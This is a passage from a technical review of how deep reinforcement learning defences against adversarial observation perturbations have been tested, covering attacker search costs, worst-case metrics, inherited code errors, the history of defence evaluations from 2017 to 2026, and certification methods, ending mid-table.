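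MinBest gets the sign for every pixel from one gradient calculation. PA-AD also uses the gradient, so before any training it does about as much damage as MAD, while SA-RL's perturbations start out as noise. PA-AD's director then only has to learn which move to force, and forcing a move is easy. In a separate test at a budget of 0.005, Sun and colleagues used 100 gradient steps to push a DQN agent in Pong towards a randomly chosen move, and succeeded every time. The same procedure made an image classifier of similar design output a randomly chosen label only 15 per cent of the time.

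SA-RL and PA-AD trained for the same number of frames, 5 million against the DQN agents and 10 million against the A2C agents. SA-RL might do better with far more training. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task with four numbers in each observation, the two attacks ended at the same score.

Access to the gradient doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. Sun and colleagues also attacked a RADIAL agent on RoadRunner, with a budget of 3/255 and 30 gradient steps per perturbation. The agent scored 39,102 points without an attack and slightly more, 39,866, under MinQ. Random noise reduced its score to 23,766, and PA-AD reduced it to 1,366.

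### One setting in 216

SA-RL can work on robot tasks, where observations are short, but it needs the right settings. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues trained attackers with 216 combinations of learning rates and other settings against an undefended agent that scored 4,472 without an attack. Only one of the SA-RL attackers lowered the score to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. About a tenth of the PA-AD attackers lowered it to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000.

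A tester who picks 30 of the 216 SA-RL configurations at random has a 14 per cent chance of including the one that works, and picking 100 raises the chance to 46 per cent. For PA-AD, 30 random picks would include at least one of the strongest tenth of configurations about 96 per cent of the time. If all 30 attackers fail, the tester can't tell from the scores whether the victim is robust or the attackers were weak.

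Reusing settings that worked on another agent would save much of this search. Andam and colleagues tested whether this works. They trained agents with six defences, attacked each with 432 PA-AD configurations, and listed the strongest 5 per cent (about 22) for each defence. They compared the lists using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that share 11 have a similarity of one-third.

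The similarities were low, and Andam and colleagues conclude that a tester has to retune the attacker for each defence. Low overlap alone doesn't show how much less damage a reused configuration would do than a retuned one. If 60 configurations were about equally strong, which 22 ranked highest would be largely a matter of luck. But the result still counts against comparisons that train PA-AD the same way for every victim, as Belaire and colleagues did in their ACoE tests.

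### 2,328 attackers for each defence

For their own comparison of defences, Andam and colleagues trained every configuration in a fixed grid, with three random seeds for each.

| Attack | Configurations | Attackers | Training steps for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 0.2 or 1 million |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 2 million |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 2 million |

Each agent faces 2,328 attackers, compared with the 30 to 200 described as typical of earlier work. Together, the attackers train on about 4.2 billion simulated steps, roughly 2,000 times the number needed to train one victim.

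Attacking all six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or more than five days on a 64-core machine. That is 1,382 CPU-hours per defence and 36 minutes per attacker, not counting the tuning of the defences. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight methods with the same three attacks and reports about 11,056 CPU-hours per environment, which is also 1,382 per method.

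The main comparison by Andam and colleagues covers HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d but not Ant, where the search would take longer. Sun and colleagues took 4.88 hours to train one SA-RL attacker on Ant and 1.92 hours on Walker2d, partly because they used more training steps on Ant.

A random sample of configurations might find an equally strong attacker with less computation than the full grid. Andam and colleagues tested this with Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA agents, drawing 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations from the same ranges as the grid. None of the samples produced a stronger attack than the grid, but the larger ones came close. Searching 56 configurations takes well under half the computation of searching all 144. A similar saving is unlikely for an attack like SA-RL on Walker2d, where one configuration in 216 worked.

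### Mean, minimum and CVaR

After running so many attackers, a tester has to summarize the results in a few numbers. Suppose a tester runs the same ten attackers against two agents. Agent A scores 4,500 under nine of them and 200 under the tenth. Agent B scores 3,500 under all ten.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 4,070 | 3,500 |
| Median | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 3,640 | 3,500 |
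| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 2,350 | 3,500 |
| Minimum | 200 | 3,500 |

Agent A ranks first by both mean and median score, although one attacker within the budget makes it fail almost completely. Andam and colleagues found the same problem when they tested five real agents against 432 PA-AD attackers. One agent had no catastrophic scores, but it ranked below another agent that did, by both mean and median.

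They recommend the minimum, together with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the mean over the worst fraction α of attackers. With n scores sorted from lowest to highest and k = αn,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_{(i)}$$

The choice of α can change which defence ranks higher, as in the example. On Walker2d, the lowest score is 2,155 for Advis and 401 for the SA-PPO smoothing defence. Advis also has the higher CVaR for α up to 0.02, but SA-PPO's is higher for larger α. Few attackers find SA-PPO's worst failures, so a small attack suite would probably miss them.

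Attacker configurations don't have probabilities, as outcomes in finance do, so an agent's CVaR depends on how many useless configurations the tester includes. Suppose the tester adds ten attackers to the example that each leave agent A with 4,500 points. The worst fifth now contains four attackers instead of two, and agent A's CVaR rises from 2,350 to 3,425, although its minimum is still 200. The minimum is the right measure for a claim about the worst case, while CVaR gives some idea of how hard the failure is to find.

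Andam and colleagues run each attacker for 1,000 episodes, which makes the minimum depend much less on luck than with 50. But they summarise those episodes by the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters. If an attacker makes a walker fall immediately in one episode out of five, those falls don't affect its score. The agent's expected return under any attack is an upper bound on its worst-case return, but the interquartile mean isn't guaranteed to be one.

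### When Robust Sarsa beats both planners

Robust Sarsa is myopic, so it has an objective gap that SA-RL and PA-AD don't. Yet it beat both of them in 10 of the 18 comparisons by Andam and colleagues, while SA-RL came first in seven and PA-AD in one. Some of these wins are negligible. Against SA-PPO on HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa beat PA-AD by about one point. Others are very large:

| Task | Victim | Clean | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
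| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah | Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |

Against PA-ATLA on Walker2d, none of the 1,896 attackers that plan brings the score below 3,737, while the 432 that don't plan bring it down to 1,624. The best PA-AD attacker therefore has an optimisation gap of at least 2,113 points. If a myopic attack does clearly more damage than a planning attack with the same budget, a tester can conclude that the search for the planning attacker has failed.

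PA-AD had three times as many attackers as Robust Sarsa, and each trained for longer, so the amount of search can't explain the result. Robust Sarsa may have the easier learning problem. It only has to predict a frozen victim's return from recorded steps, and the victim's gradient then supplies the perturbation. SA-RL and PA-AD have to learn by trial and error which behaviour does damage, and the data they learn from shifts as they change. PA-ATLA may also have learned to resist PA-AD attacks in particular, because it trains against a PA-AD attacker.

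Robust Sarsa can't replace the other attacks, though. Without SA-RL, the lowest score for Advis on Walker2d would have been 3,190 instead of 2,155.

### WocaR, from first place to last

In the 2022 tests by Liang and colleagues, WocaR had the highest worst score of the six kinds of agent on all four tasks. In the 2026 comparison it has the lowest of six on all three tasks. The change is largest on HalfCheetah:

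| Defence | Clean, 2022 | Lowest, 2022 | Clean, 2026 | Lowest, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 2,512 | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 4,724 | 2,674 | 4,054 | 4,028 |
| ATLA | 6,157 | 2,576 | 5,401 | 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 3,840 | 4,294 | 1,934 |
| WocaR | 6,032 | 4,269 | 5,666 | −89 |

It is tempting to conclude that the larger search exposed a weakness that the earlier tests had missed. But more attackers can only lower the worst score of a given victim, and the worst scores of SA-PPO and RADIAL went up by more than 1,200 points. Something other than the number of attackers must have changed, and it may have affected WocaR as well. The two tests differ in several ways:

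- **Agents.** Andam and colleagues wrote their own version of each defence and trained new agents. The older saved agents load only in the old code and an old version of the simulator.
- **Smoothing.** They left out the smoothing loss that earlier papers had added to other defences, so that each method would stand on its own.
- **Network.** Their agents have no memory. The 2022 WocaR agents used a recurrent network.
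- **Simulator.** They used version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks, where the older code bases rely on version 2.
- **Attackers.** They trained 2,328 per agent, and Liang and colleagues trained about 230.
- **Choice of agent.** They searched for settings and kept the agents that did best under attack. Liang and colleagues reported an agent of medium performance out of 30.

The missing smoothing loss is the explanation that best fits the HalfCheetah scores. Scores fell for ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR, which were all trained without it, and rose for SA-PPO and RADIAL, which smooth the policy by design. Liang and colleagues also found that removing the loss made WocaR less robust on all four tasks. However, their WocaR agents without it still did better than ATLA agents, so their results don't predict a score near zero. Smoothing also can't fully explain the scores because the worst scores of SA-PPO and RADIAL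 fell on Walker2d too, from 1,042 to 401 and from 1,395 to 543.

Each group also tested a defence of its own, which came first in its comparison. In the 2026 tests, Advis has the highest worst score on all three tasks: 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. These results don't show that the testing was unfair, but people tend to know how to tune their own method better than a rival's.

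Advis itself relies on a partly myopic picture of the attacker. From guaranteed limits on the network's outputs, it calculates how far an allowed perturbation could change the probability of each action that the agent took. Actions that turned out better than expected get the lowest possible probability, and the others get the highest. Writing $\pi^{wc}$ for these worst-case probabilities, Advis multiplies the return of each recorded episode by

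$$\rho=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

to estimate the return under attack. The product runs over many steps, so repeated attacks do count. But whether an action turned out better than expected depends on episodes without an attacker, as in MinQ. In the earlier example with the payoffs 10 and −20, this rule would discourage the action that leads to the −20.

The score of −89 is good evidence that the new WocaR agents are not robust on HalfCheetah. It is unknown whether the 2022 agents would also have collapsed, because they were never tested against the larger search. Running that search against them in the old simulator would separate the effect of the search from that of retraining.

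### A solver error in inherited code

Researchers often build a new defence on the code of an older one, so mistakes can spread. Andam and colleagues report a mistake in the original SA-PPO code that most later code bases inherited.

Let R(ŝ) be the change in the policy's output that SA-PPO penalises. One way of finding its largest value is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which climbs the gradient of R and adds random noise at every step:

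$$\hat s_{k+1}=\mathrm{proj}\Big(\hat s_k+\eta\nabla R(\hat s_k)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\zeta\Big)$$

Here proj keeps the result within the budget, η is the step size, β sets the noise level and ζ is a random draw. The search starts at the true state, where the gradient is zero, so only the noise can start it moving. The faulty code multiplies the noise by η a second time. With a budget of 0.15 and ten steps, η is 0.015, which makes the noise about 67 times too small. Training usually starts with a budget near zero and increases it gradually, so the noise is almost zero early on. The search then stays close to the true state and finds hardly any change, so the penalty is very small.

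Andam and colleagues describe this as a training problem. It affects agents whose smoothing loss relied on SGLD, but not those that used guaranteed output limits, such as the SA-PPO agents in the 2022 tests. For WocaR, Liang and colleagues name SGLD in their pseudocode but output limits in their list of settings, so it is unclear whether the problem affected their agents.

An agent trained with an error of this kind is still as weak as the attack shows, but the attack score may understate what the defence could achieve with correct code.

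The error could affect evaluation through MAD, which searches for the same quantity R. If the test code used the same faulty routine, MAD would have been too weak and the scores under it too high. The error can't have disabled MAD completely, since MAD still greatly lowered the scores of undefended agents. Nothing in the error's description suggests that it affected Robust Sarsa, SA-RL or PA-AD, which supply most of the lowest scores.

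The training code differs from the papers in other ways. The released RADIAL code uses a different loss from the one in the paper. The WocaR code calculates the actions an attacker could cause with a perturbation of 0.01 on every task, although the attack budget on HalfCheetah is 0.15. It also leaves out the weights that should make smoothing stronger in critical states.

One difference in how PA-AD was implemented does matter for evaluation. According to Andam and colleagues, the original experiments on robot tasks used an actor designed for discrete actions, which pushes the victim's action as far as possible in roughly the direction the director chooses. They say their version uses the loss recommended for continuous actions, which aims at a target action. The formula for this loss in their appendix omits the target and, taken literally, would turn PA-AD into MAD. This is probably a misprint,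 because the formula in the main text includes the target, and the scores of their 432 configurations differ more than they would if the director had no influence.

The change of actor may partly explain why PA-AD was usually the strongest attack in the older tests but rarely in the new ones. An actor that always pushes as far as it can does considerable damage even before the director has learned anything, while an actor that aims at a target depends on the director to choose a harmful one.

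## What published defences were tested against, 2017 to 2026

In an appendix to the ACoE paper, Belaire and colleagues write that before about 2023, researchers tested robust agents only against myopic attackers, which don't plan ahead, and that "long-horizon adversarial actors were not considered". They say more recent work has added the PA-AD attack, which they cite as a 2023 paper.

The date given for PA-AD, at least, is wrong. Sun and colleagues posted it in June 2021 and presented it at a conference in 2022. The table below lists the attackers each paper tested against and how far ahead the most far-sighted one planned. "Future reward" means the attacker counted reward up to the end of the episode but ignored its own later perturbations, as Robust Sarsa does.

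RS-DQN, by Fischer and colleagues (2019), trains a second "student" network so that the robustness constraints interfere less with learning the Q values. CARRL, by Everett and colleagues (2020), picks actions by their worst-case value. According to Sun and colleagues, Russo and Proutiere (2021) reduce each game image to a small set of features and train an attacker on those.

For CARRL and Protected, the table gives tests from later papers. The CARRL tests come from *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023), which presents the RAD defence, and the Protected tests come from the ACoE paper.

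| Date | Attack or defence | Attackers in the tests | Furthest planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Huang and colleagues, attack | FGSM | none |
| 2017 | Lin and colleagues, attacks | strategically timed, enchanting | path to a target state |
| 2017 | Kos and Song, attack and defence | gradient attacks, some timed by the value function | none |
| 2017 | Pattanaik and colleagues, attack and defence | attacks on the Q function | future reward |
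| 2019 | Gleave and colleagues, attack and defence | opponents trained over whole games | whole episode |
| 2019 | RS-DQN, defence | PGD | none |
| 2020 | SA-PPO and its DQN version, defence | noise, critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, PGD | future reward |
| 2020 | CARRL, defence | PGD, trained attacker (both in 2023) | whole episode |
| January 2021 | ATLA, attack and defence | noise, critic attack, MAD, snooping, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL | whole episode |
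| 2021 | Russo and Proutiere, attack | attacker trained on image features | whole episode |
| June 2021 | PA-AD and PA-ATLA, attack and defence | noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD | whole episode |
| November 2021 | RADIAL (first posted in 2020), defence | PGD, MAD | none |
| 2022 | WocaR, defence | MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD | whole episode |
| 2023 | RAD, defence | PGD, MAD, trained attacker, strategically timed, critical point | whole episode |
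| 2024 | Protected, defence | MAD, PGD, PA-AD (in 2025) | whole episode |
| 2025 | ACoE, defence | PGD, MAD, strategically timed, critical point, PA-AD | whole episode |
| 2026 | Advis, defence | Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD | whole episode |

### Right until 2020, wrong from 2021

The claim fits most of the early defences. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kos and Song trained the agent on frames perturbed by gradient attacks. Zhang and colleagues also say that Pattanaik and colleagues focused mainly on changes to the physics and tested false observations only to a limited extent, against relatively weak attackers.

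SA-PPO is the most surprising case. The 2020 paper that introduced it includes a lemma showing that finding the optimal attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The group behind the paper could have trained such an attacker, but SA-PPO was tested only against noise, a critic-based attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa and a combination of the last two. The group knew about the limitation, because that same year it called MAD myopic when explaining why Robust Sarsa does more damage.

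The claim is wrong from January 2021 onward, because ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR were all tested against attackers that plan for the whole episode. Belaire and colleagues cite WocaR as a 2022 paper, so the claim fails even if the date of PA-AD is left uncorrected. Their definition of a myopic attacker, taken literally, excludes the Q-function attacks of 2017, which would make the claim wrong even earlier.

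Until the end of 2020, researchers tested defences against false observations almost entirely with myopic attackers, although Lin and colleagues had published a planning attack in 2017 and Xiao and colleagues had published another in 2019. After 2020, some papers used planning attackers and some didn't.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues re-tested the 2017 defence by Pattanaik and colleagues. They compared the defended agent's lowest score across six attacks with that of an undefended agent. The defended agent scored lower on Hopper and Walker2d (733 against 1,086 on Walker2d), but higher on Ant (−672 against −872) and HalfCheetah (447 against −660).

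Adding a planning attacker didn't always make a test harder. In the 2020 tests, a combination of two myopic attacks, Robust Sarsa and MAD, reduced an SA-PPO agent's score on Walker2d to 2,076. In the 2021 tests, the lowest score for SA-PPO on the same task was 2,908, under the planning attacker SA-RL. The agent is probably the same, since both papers give a clean return of 4,487 with a standard deviation of 61. The newer, larger set of attacks therefore gave a looser bound on the agent's worst-case score.

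RADIAL is the clearest example of the mixed practice after 2020. Oikarinen and colleagues revised their paper in November 2021, ten months after ATLA appeared, but their main results still use PGD and MAD, along with two measures that don't depend on a chosen attacker. They cite Lin and colleagues and Gleave and colleagues, but not ATLA or PA-AD. For the robot tasks, they used the 2020 SA-PPO code and tested only with MAD, although Robust Sarsa, another myopic attack, had done more damage than MAD to every SA-PPO agent in the 2020 tests.

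The Atari results from Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that PGD was too weak to test much. An undefended A3C agent kept the maximum Pong score of 21 under PGD at a budget of 3/255, so the test can't show what a defence adds. The researchers attribute the result to the agent's network design and more random training, and elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that untargeted PGD is weak. The design and training may be part of the explanation, but Sun and colleagues used MinBest, another myopic attack, to cut an undefended A2C agent's Pong score from 20 to −4 at less than a twentieth of that budget.

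### Opponents trained over whole games

*Adversarial Policies* had already reported in 2019 what a planning attacker can do to agents that seemed robust. Its attacker controls the victim's opponent in a two-player game, so it can affect what the victim sees only through the opponent's movements.

Another team, Bansal and colleagues (2018), had trained the victims through self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. In self-play, an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. This exposes it to many styles of play, and researchers expected the trained agent to hold up against new opponents. The games, simulated in MuJoCo, are a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling with humanoid or four-legged robots, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner has to get past a blocker.

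The attack works as follows:

1. Freeze the victim's policy.
2. Train an opponent against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's own training.
3. Reward the opponent only when the game ends, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw.
4. Repeat with five random seeds and keep the best opponent.

Because of the third step, an attacker that looked only at the next reward would have had no reward to guide it until the game was nearly over, so the opponent had to learn which actions increased its total reward over a whole game.

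In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker wins 47 per cent of games, while the adversarial blocker wins 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The researchers replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value to test whether the runner was reacting to what it saw.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Original adversarial blocker wins |
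| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | at most 1% |
| Sees the blocker, with further training against both | 57% | about 10% |

Blinding the runner makes it lose more often to a normal blocker but almost never to the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes, not by getting in its way. A blocker that moves at random or stays still wins less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result.

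The attack was less successful in other games. In humanoid sumo a fallen wrestler loses, so the adversary can't lie down, and it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games when trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normal opponents did. With four-legged robots it won far less often. The researchers suggest this is because the adversary controls only 15 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 24 in the humanoid version. A simpler explanation may be that a robot with four legs is harder to topple.

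The last row of the table shows a defence. The researchers trained the runner further against both the adversarial blocker and the normal one, which cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. They then froze the improved runner and trained a new adversarial blocker against it. The new blocker won at least as often as the first adversary originally had, and it also beat the original runner, but it won by lying flat and tripping its opponent. The further training may have removed the confusion that the first adversary exploited, but the researchers would have missed the remaining weakness if they had tested the improved runner only against that adversary.

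The paper describes its attack as a lower bound on how exploitable a victim is, by the same inequality that applies to observation attacks. The victim had faced many opponents in self-play, but none trained specifically to beat its frozen policy.

How much this weakens the claim about 2023 depends on the definition of an observation attack. These games have no budget ε, and the adversary can use physical contact, as the second blocker did. But Belaire and colleagues list the work among attacks on observations, so by their own grouping, researchers had tested a defence against a long-horizon attacker in 2019. The experiments don't measure how much planning contributed, because they didn't include a myopic opponent that was otherwise equally well trained.

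### Why defences lagged behind attacks

Early defences drew on work in image classification. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy network that receives images and picks one of a few moves behaves much like a classifier, and that this allowed Fischer and colleagues to use existing classifier defences. Oikarinen and colleagues write that most defences had been developed for classification and few for deep reinforcement learning.

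It seems likely that researchers took the tests from image classification along with the methods, though neither group says so. A classifier's answer for one image doesn't affect which image comes next, so an attacker has nothing to plan, and the best attack on each image is also the worst case overall. An agent's action does affect what it sees next, so the per-step attack still runs without code changes but is no longer guaranteed to be the worst case.

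The reason authors state most directly is the extra computation and samples needed to train an attacker. Liang and colleagues write that training one along with the agent doubles both, and that the attacker's learning problem can be harder than the agent's. On Walker2d, their WocaR defence needed about half as many samples and half as much time as PA-ATLA.

Testing a defence can take far longer than training it, because a tester needs many attackers. In the 2020 work on SA-PPO, an undefended DQN agent for RoadRunner took about 15 hours to train. Training a hundred attackers for that long each would take about two months on the same machine, whereas PGD needs no training.

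Still, the compute needed to train attackers can't be the whole explanation. In 2019, *Adversarial Policies* trained five attackers for each victim, and each attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores. By January 2021, each agent in the ATLA tests had faced hundreds of attackers, though most needed little compute compared with an attacker for Atari.

Until PA-AD appeared in June 2021, teams testing Atari defences also had no convenient planning attack that worked on the full image. SA-RL hardly works on images, and Russo and Proutiere's approach requires someone to choose suitable features, which takes expert knowledge according to Sun and colleagues. The lack of such an attack partly excuses the RADIAL tests on Atari, but not those on robot tasks, where SA-RL was available and worked.

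Researchers also reuse each other's code and test conditions. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same four Atari games and the same PGD test as the SA-PPO paper, saying they wanted a fair comparison. Belaire and colleagues built RAD into the WocaR code and used the three robot tasks common in earlier work. This is sensible for each paper, but it makes switching to a better attack a lot of work, because the old scores are no longer comparable and someone has to obtain all the older agents and attack them again. No author gives this extra work as a reason for staying with a weak attack, so that explanation is an inference.

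Up to 2022, every defence in the table that was tested against a planning attacker in its own paper came from a team that had developed such an attacker. The ATLA team developed SA-RL, the PA-ATLA team developed PA-AD, and the same four people developed WocaR and PA-AD. A team with its own attack has working code, knows the settings, and has an interest in showing what the attack can do. Other teams had only the published papers and code, and at first that doesn't seem to have been enough to get them to test against planning attackers.

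### The same scores under two names

The 2023 RAD paper contains an earlier version of the claim. Belaire and colleagues write that, unlike previous work on robust reinforcement learning, they also use attackers that plan further ahead than "greedy" ones. These longer-horizon attackers are the strategically timed attack and the critical point attack.

One of the attackers they group with the greedy ones, the worst-case policy attacker, does plan. It is a Q-learning agent that trains against the victim, can perturb every step and learns to minimise the victim's overall return. It has the same objective as SA-RL but uses a different learning algorithm and a limited choice of perturbations. In their driving tasks, it slightly shifts the observed position of a nearby car, and in Atari games it moves the picture up or down by several pixels. On MuJoCo, they used MAD instead.

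In a motorway task where the agent should stay in the fast lane and avoid collisions, this attacker made a large difference for some defences:

| Defence | No attack | PGD | Worst-case policy attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RADIAL | 28.6 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| CARRL | 24.4 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| WocaR | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RAD (PPO version) | 21.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

RADIAL ranks second under PGD and last under the trained attacker. The two attacks had different budgets, however. PGD had a budget of 3/255, while the trained attacker's range was on average 20 per cent larger than the one RAD samples during its own training. The lower scores under the trained attacker may therefore come partly from larger perturbations.

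All 30 scores in the 2023 column for the worst-case policy attacker, which cover five kinds of agent on two driving tasks and four Atari games, reappear in the ACoE paper's column for MAD. One of these labels must be wrong. If the 2023 label is correct, the ACoE paper presents results from a long-horizon attacker as evidence about a myopic one, and its tables don't show which of the two its new agents faced.

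The two papers report identical PGD scores for RADIAL and WocaR on MuJoCo, but the 2023 paper gives the PGD budget as 5/255, or about 0.02, and the ACoE paper gives it as 0.1. On HalfCheetah, WocaR's MAD and PGD scores are unchanged between the papers, but its clean return rises from 3,993 to 5,220. The 2023 paper describes its scores as means over 50 random seeds, while the ACoE paper describes its scores as means over five separately trained policies with 50 episodes each. These scores can't support fine comparisons between myopic and planning attackers, or between attacks with different budgets.

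The PA-AD scores in the ACoE paper are not affected, because the 2023 paper doesn't report any.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In the ACoE paper, the table for PA-AD covers only the four MuJoCo tasks, and the tables for driving and Atari list only MAD and PGD. Some scores in those tables may come from a trained attacker, but according to their labels, the Atari tables contain only per-step attacks. PA-AD had reduced undefended Atari agents to the lowest possible scores four years earlier.

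The Atari comparison in that paper also includes two defences from other teams, BCL by Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) and CAR-DQN by Li and colleagues (2024). PGD is the only attack listed for either. Belaire and colleagues took the CAR-DQN scores from the original publication, where the attack budget was 0.02 instead of 0.1. So the CAR-DQN scores come from a weaker attack than the other defences supposedly faced.

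In 2026, the comparisons on robot tasks by Andam and colleagues and in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* both leave out MAD, the standard attack in 2020. Both use Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, which all need training. The new attack by He and colleagues also takes future reward into account.

None of these three papers relies on per-step attacks alone. But they are weak evidence about the field as a whole, especially since the two comparisons of defences are probably not independent. Both use the same attacks and the same amount of compute per method, which suggests a shared test set-up. The main comparison by Andam and colleagues also covers only robot tasks, so it does not show how the image-based defences of 2020 to 2025 would perform against a search of that size.

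## Guarantees that do not depend on a chosen attacker

The victim's return under any one attack is an upper bound on its worst-case return. A certificate is a proof, covering every attacker within the budget, that gives a lower bound on that worst case or at least limits how far the victim's behaviour can change. If the upper and lower bounds are equal, they are the worst-case return, and there is no need to search for a stronger attacker.

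Some certificates cover a single decision, and others cover the return of a whole episode. A certificate for a single decision does not by itself limit how much a planning attacker can reduce that return.

### The bound behind SA-PPO

The SA-PPO smoothing defence is based on the same theorem by Zhang and colleagues that motivates the MAD attack. The theorem limits the victim's loss from any starting state to αD, where D is the largest change in its action probabilities, in total variation distance, that an allowed perturbation can cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800 and the loss can never exceed 200, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 20 requires D to be at most about 0.001.

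For a torque drawn from a normal distribution, a distance of 0.01 means the attacker can shift the mean by only 2.5 per cent of the standard deviation. Most robot agents don't randomise at test time, so any change in the torque makes the distance 1. A DQN agent has the same problem, because D is 1 if a perturbation changes its preferred move in even one state, and 0 otherwise.

Better algebra wouldn't tighten the theorem's bound much. In an environment where one wrong action turns every later reward from +1 to −1, an attacker can raise the probability of that action from 0 to 0.01 at every step. The victim then makes the mistake after about 100 steps on average and loses about 100 points of discounted return, compared with the theorem's bound of 198. A bound that uses only D and the size of the rewards must cover such an environment, so it is just as large for a walker that recovers from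 every stumble.

The theorem is still a good reason to train an agent this way, since a smaller D lowers the limit on the damage in every environment. However, D is a poor measure for ranking trained agents. The SA-PPO agent on Ant loses nothing under MAD but falls to −1,296 points under PA-AD. SA-PPO also doesn't minimise D directly. It uses a related penalty summed over the states the agent visits in training, whereas the theorem uses the maximum over all states, including those the agent would reach only under attack.

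### Certifying one decision at a time

When an agent chooses among a few moves, a program can check a decision against all allowed perturbations at once. It passes the whole set of allowed observations through the network, layer by layer, to compute lower and upper bounds on the Q value of each move. If the lower bound for the preferred move is above the upper bound for every other move, no attacker within the budget can change the decision.

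An episode is protected if no attack can change any of its decisions. If the first decision can't change, the game reaches the same second state as it would without an attack, given the same random events. If the decision in that state can't change either, the third state is the same, and so on to the end.

In Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified every decision that SA-DQN, the DQN version of their defence, made in their test episodes at a budget of 1/255. The agent scored 21 both with and without an attack. The certificates rule out a stronger attacker for those episodes and that budget, which the attack alone could not do. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the budget to 5/255, an SA-DQN agent's score fell to −19.75.

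The guarantee weakens abruptly once a decision lacks a certificate, even if nearly all the others have one. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 decisions in an episode are certified, which is an action certification rate of 99 per cent. An attacker can wait for the first uncertified decision and force a different move there. The episode may then enter states that the check never covered, where the later certificates don't apply. If that decision comes at step 40 and rewards can't be negative, the only guaranteed reward is what the agent earned before step 40.

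The rate can also make an agent look weaker than it is. A decision without a certificate may still be safe, because the limits on the Q values are often too wide. An SA-DQN agent that Zhang and colleagues trained by gradient search had no certified decisions in Pong, yet it kept its full score of 21 under attack.

Some open decisions don't matter, either, though a count of certified decisions gives every decision equal weight. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how large a perturbation each decision of a Pong agent is certain to withstand. The certified size is small just after the launch, while the ball flies towards the opponent, and rises steeply as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. While the ball is far away, all moves have nearly the same Q value, so a tiny perturbation can reorder them, but the wrong move does little harm. When the agent has to hit the ball, the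 right move has a clearly higher Q value than the others, so the decision is harder to change.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

To bound the return, a tester can follow every path that the open decisions allow. Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest total reward over these paths the Absolute Worst-Case Reward (AWC). It is a lower bound on the worst-case return if neither the agent nor the game randomises. But with two possible moves at each of 30 open decisions, there are about a billion paths to follow.

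Their Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) follows just one:

1. Compute the limits on the Q value of each move over all allowed perturbations.
2. List the moves whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. An attacker can't force any move outside this list.
3. Of the listed moves, take the one with the lowest Q value for the true state.
4. Play that move in the simulator, add the reward and repeat from the new state.

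GWC needs no gradient search or trained attacker, and its computation grows linearly with episode length. Oikarinen and colleagues justify using it in place of AWC by comparing the two on the first 80 frames of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They checked only whether the agent was guaranteed to score its first point, using 20 runs at each of five budgets. GWC agreed with AWC in every run at three budgets and in 37 of 40 runs at the other two. In the remaining three runs, GWC was too optimistic.

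That result is encouraging, but Freeway is an easy case for a greedy rule. Moving forward is nearly always right, so the worst move now is usually part of the worst plan. In the earlier two-step example, GWC would fail as MinQ does. It would pick the action worth 9 over the one worth 10, end at +6 and miss the −20 outcome.

GWC can also be too pessimistic, because its list may contain moves that no real perturbation can cause. It is therefore neither a lower bound on the worst-case return, as AWC is, nor an upper bound, as a score under a real attack is. The next table gives results from Oikarinen and colleagues at a budget of 1/255. PGD in the table is the myopic gradient attack.

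| Game | Agent | Clean | PGD | Decisions certified | GWC |
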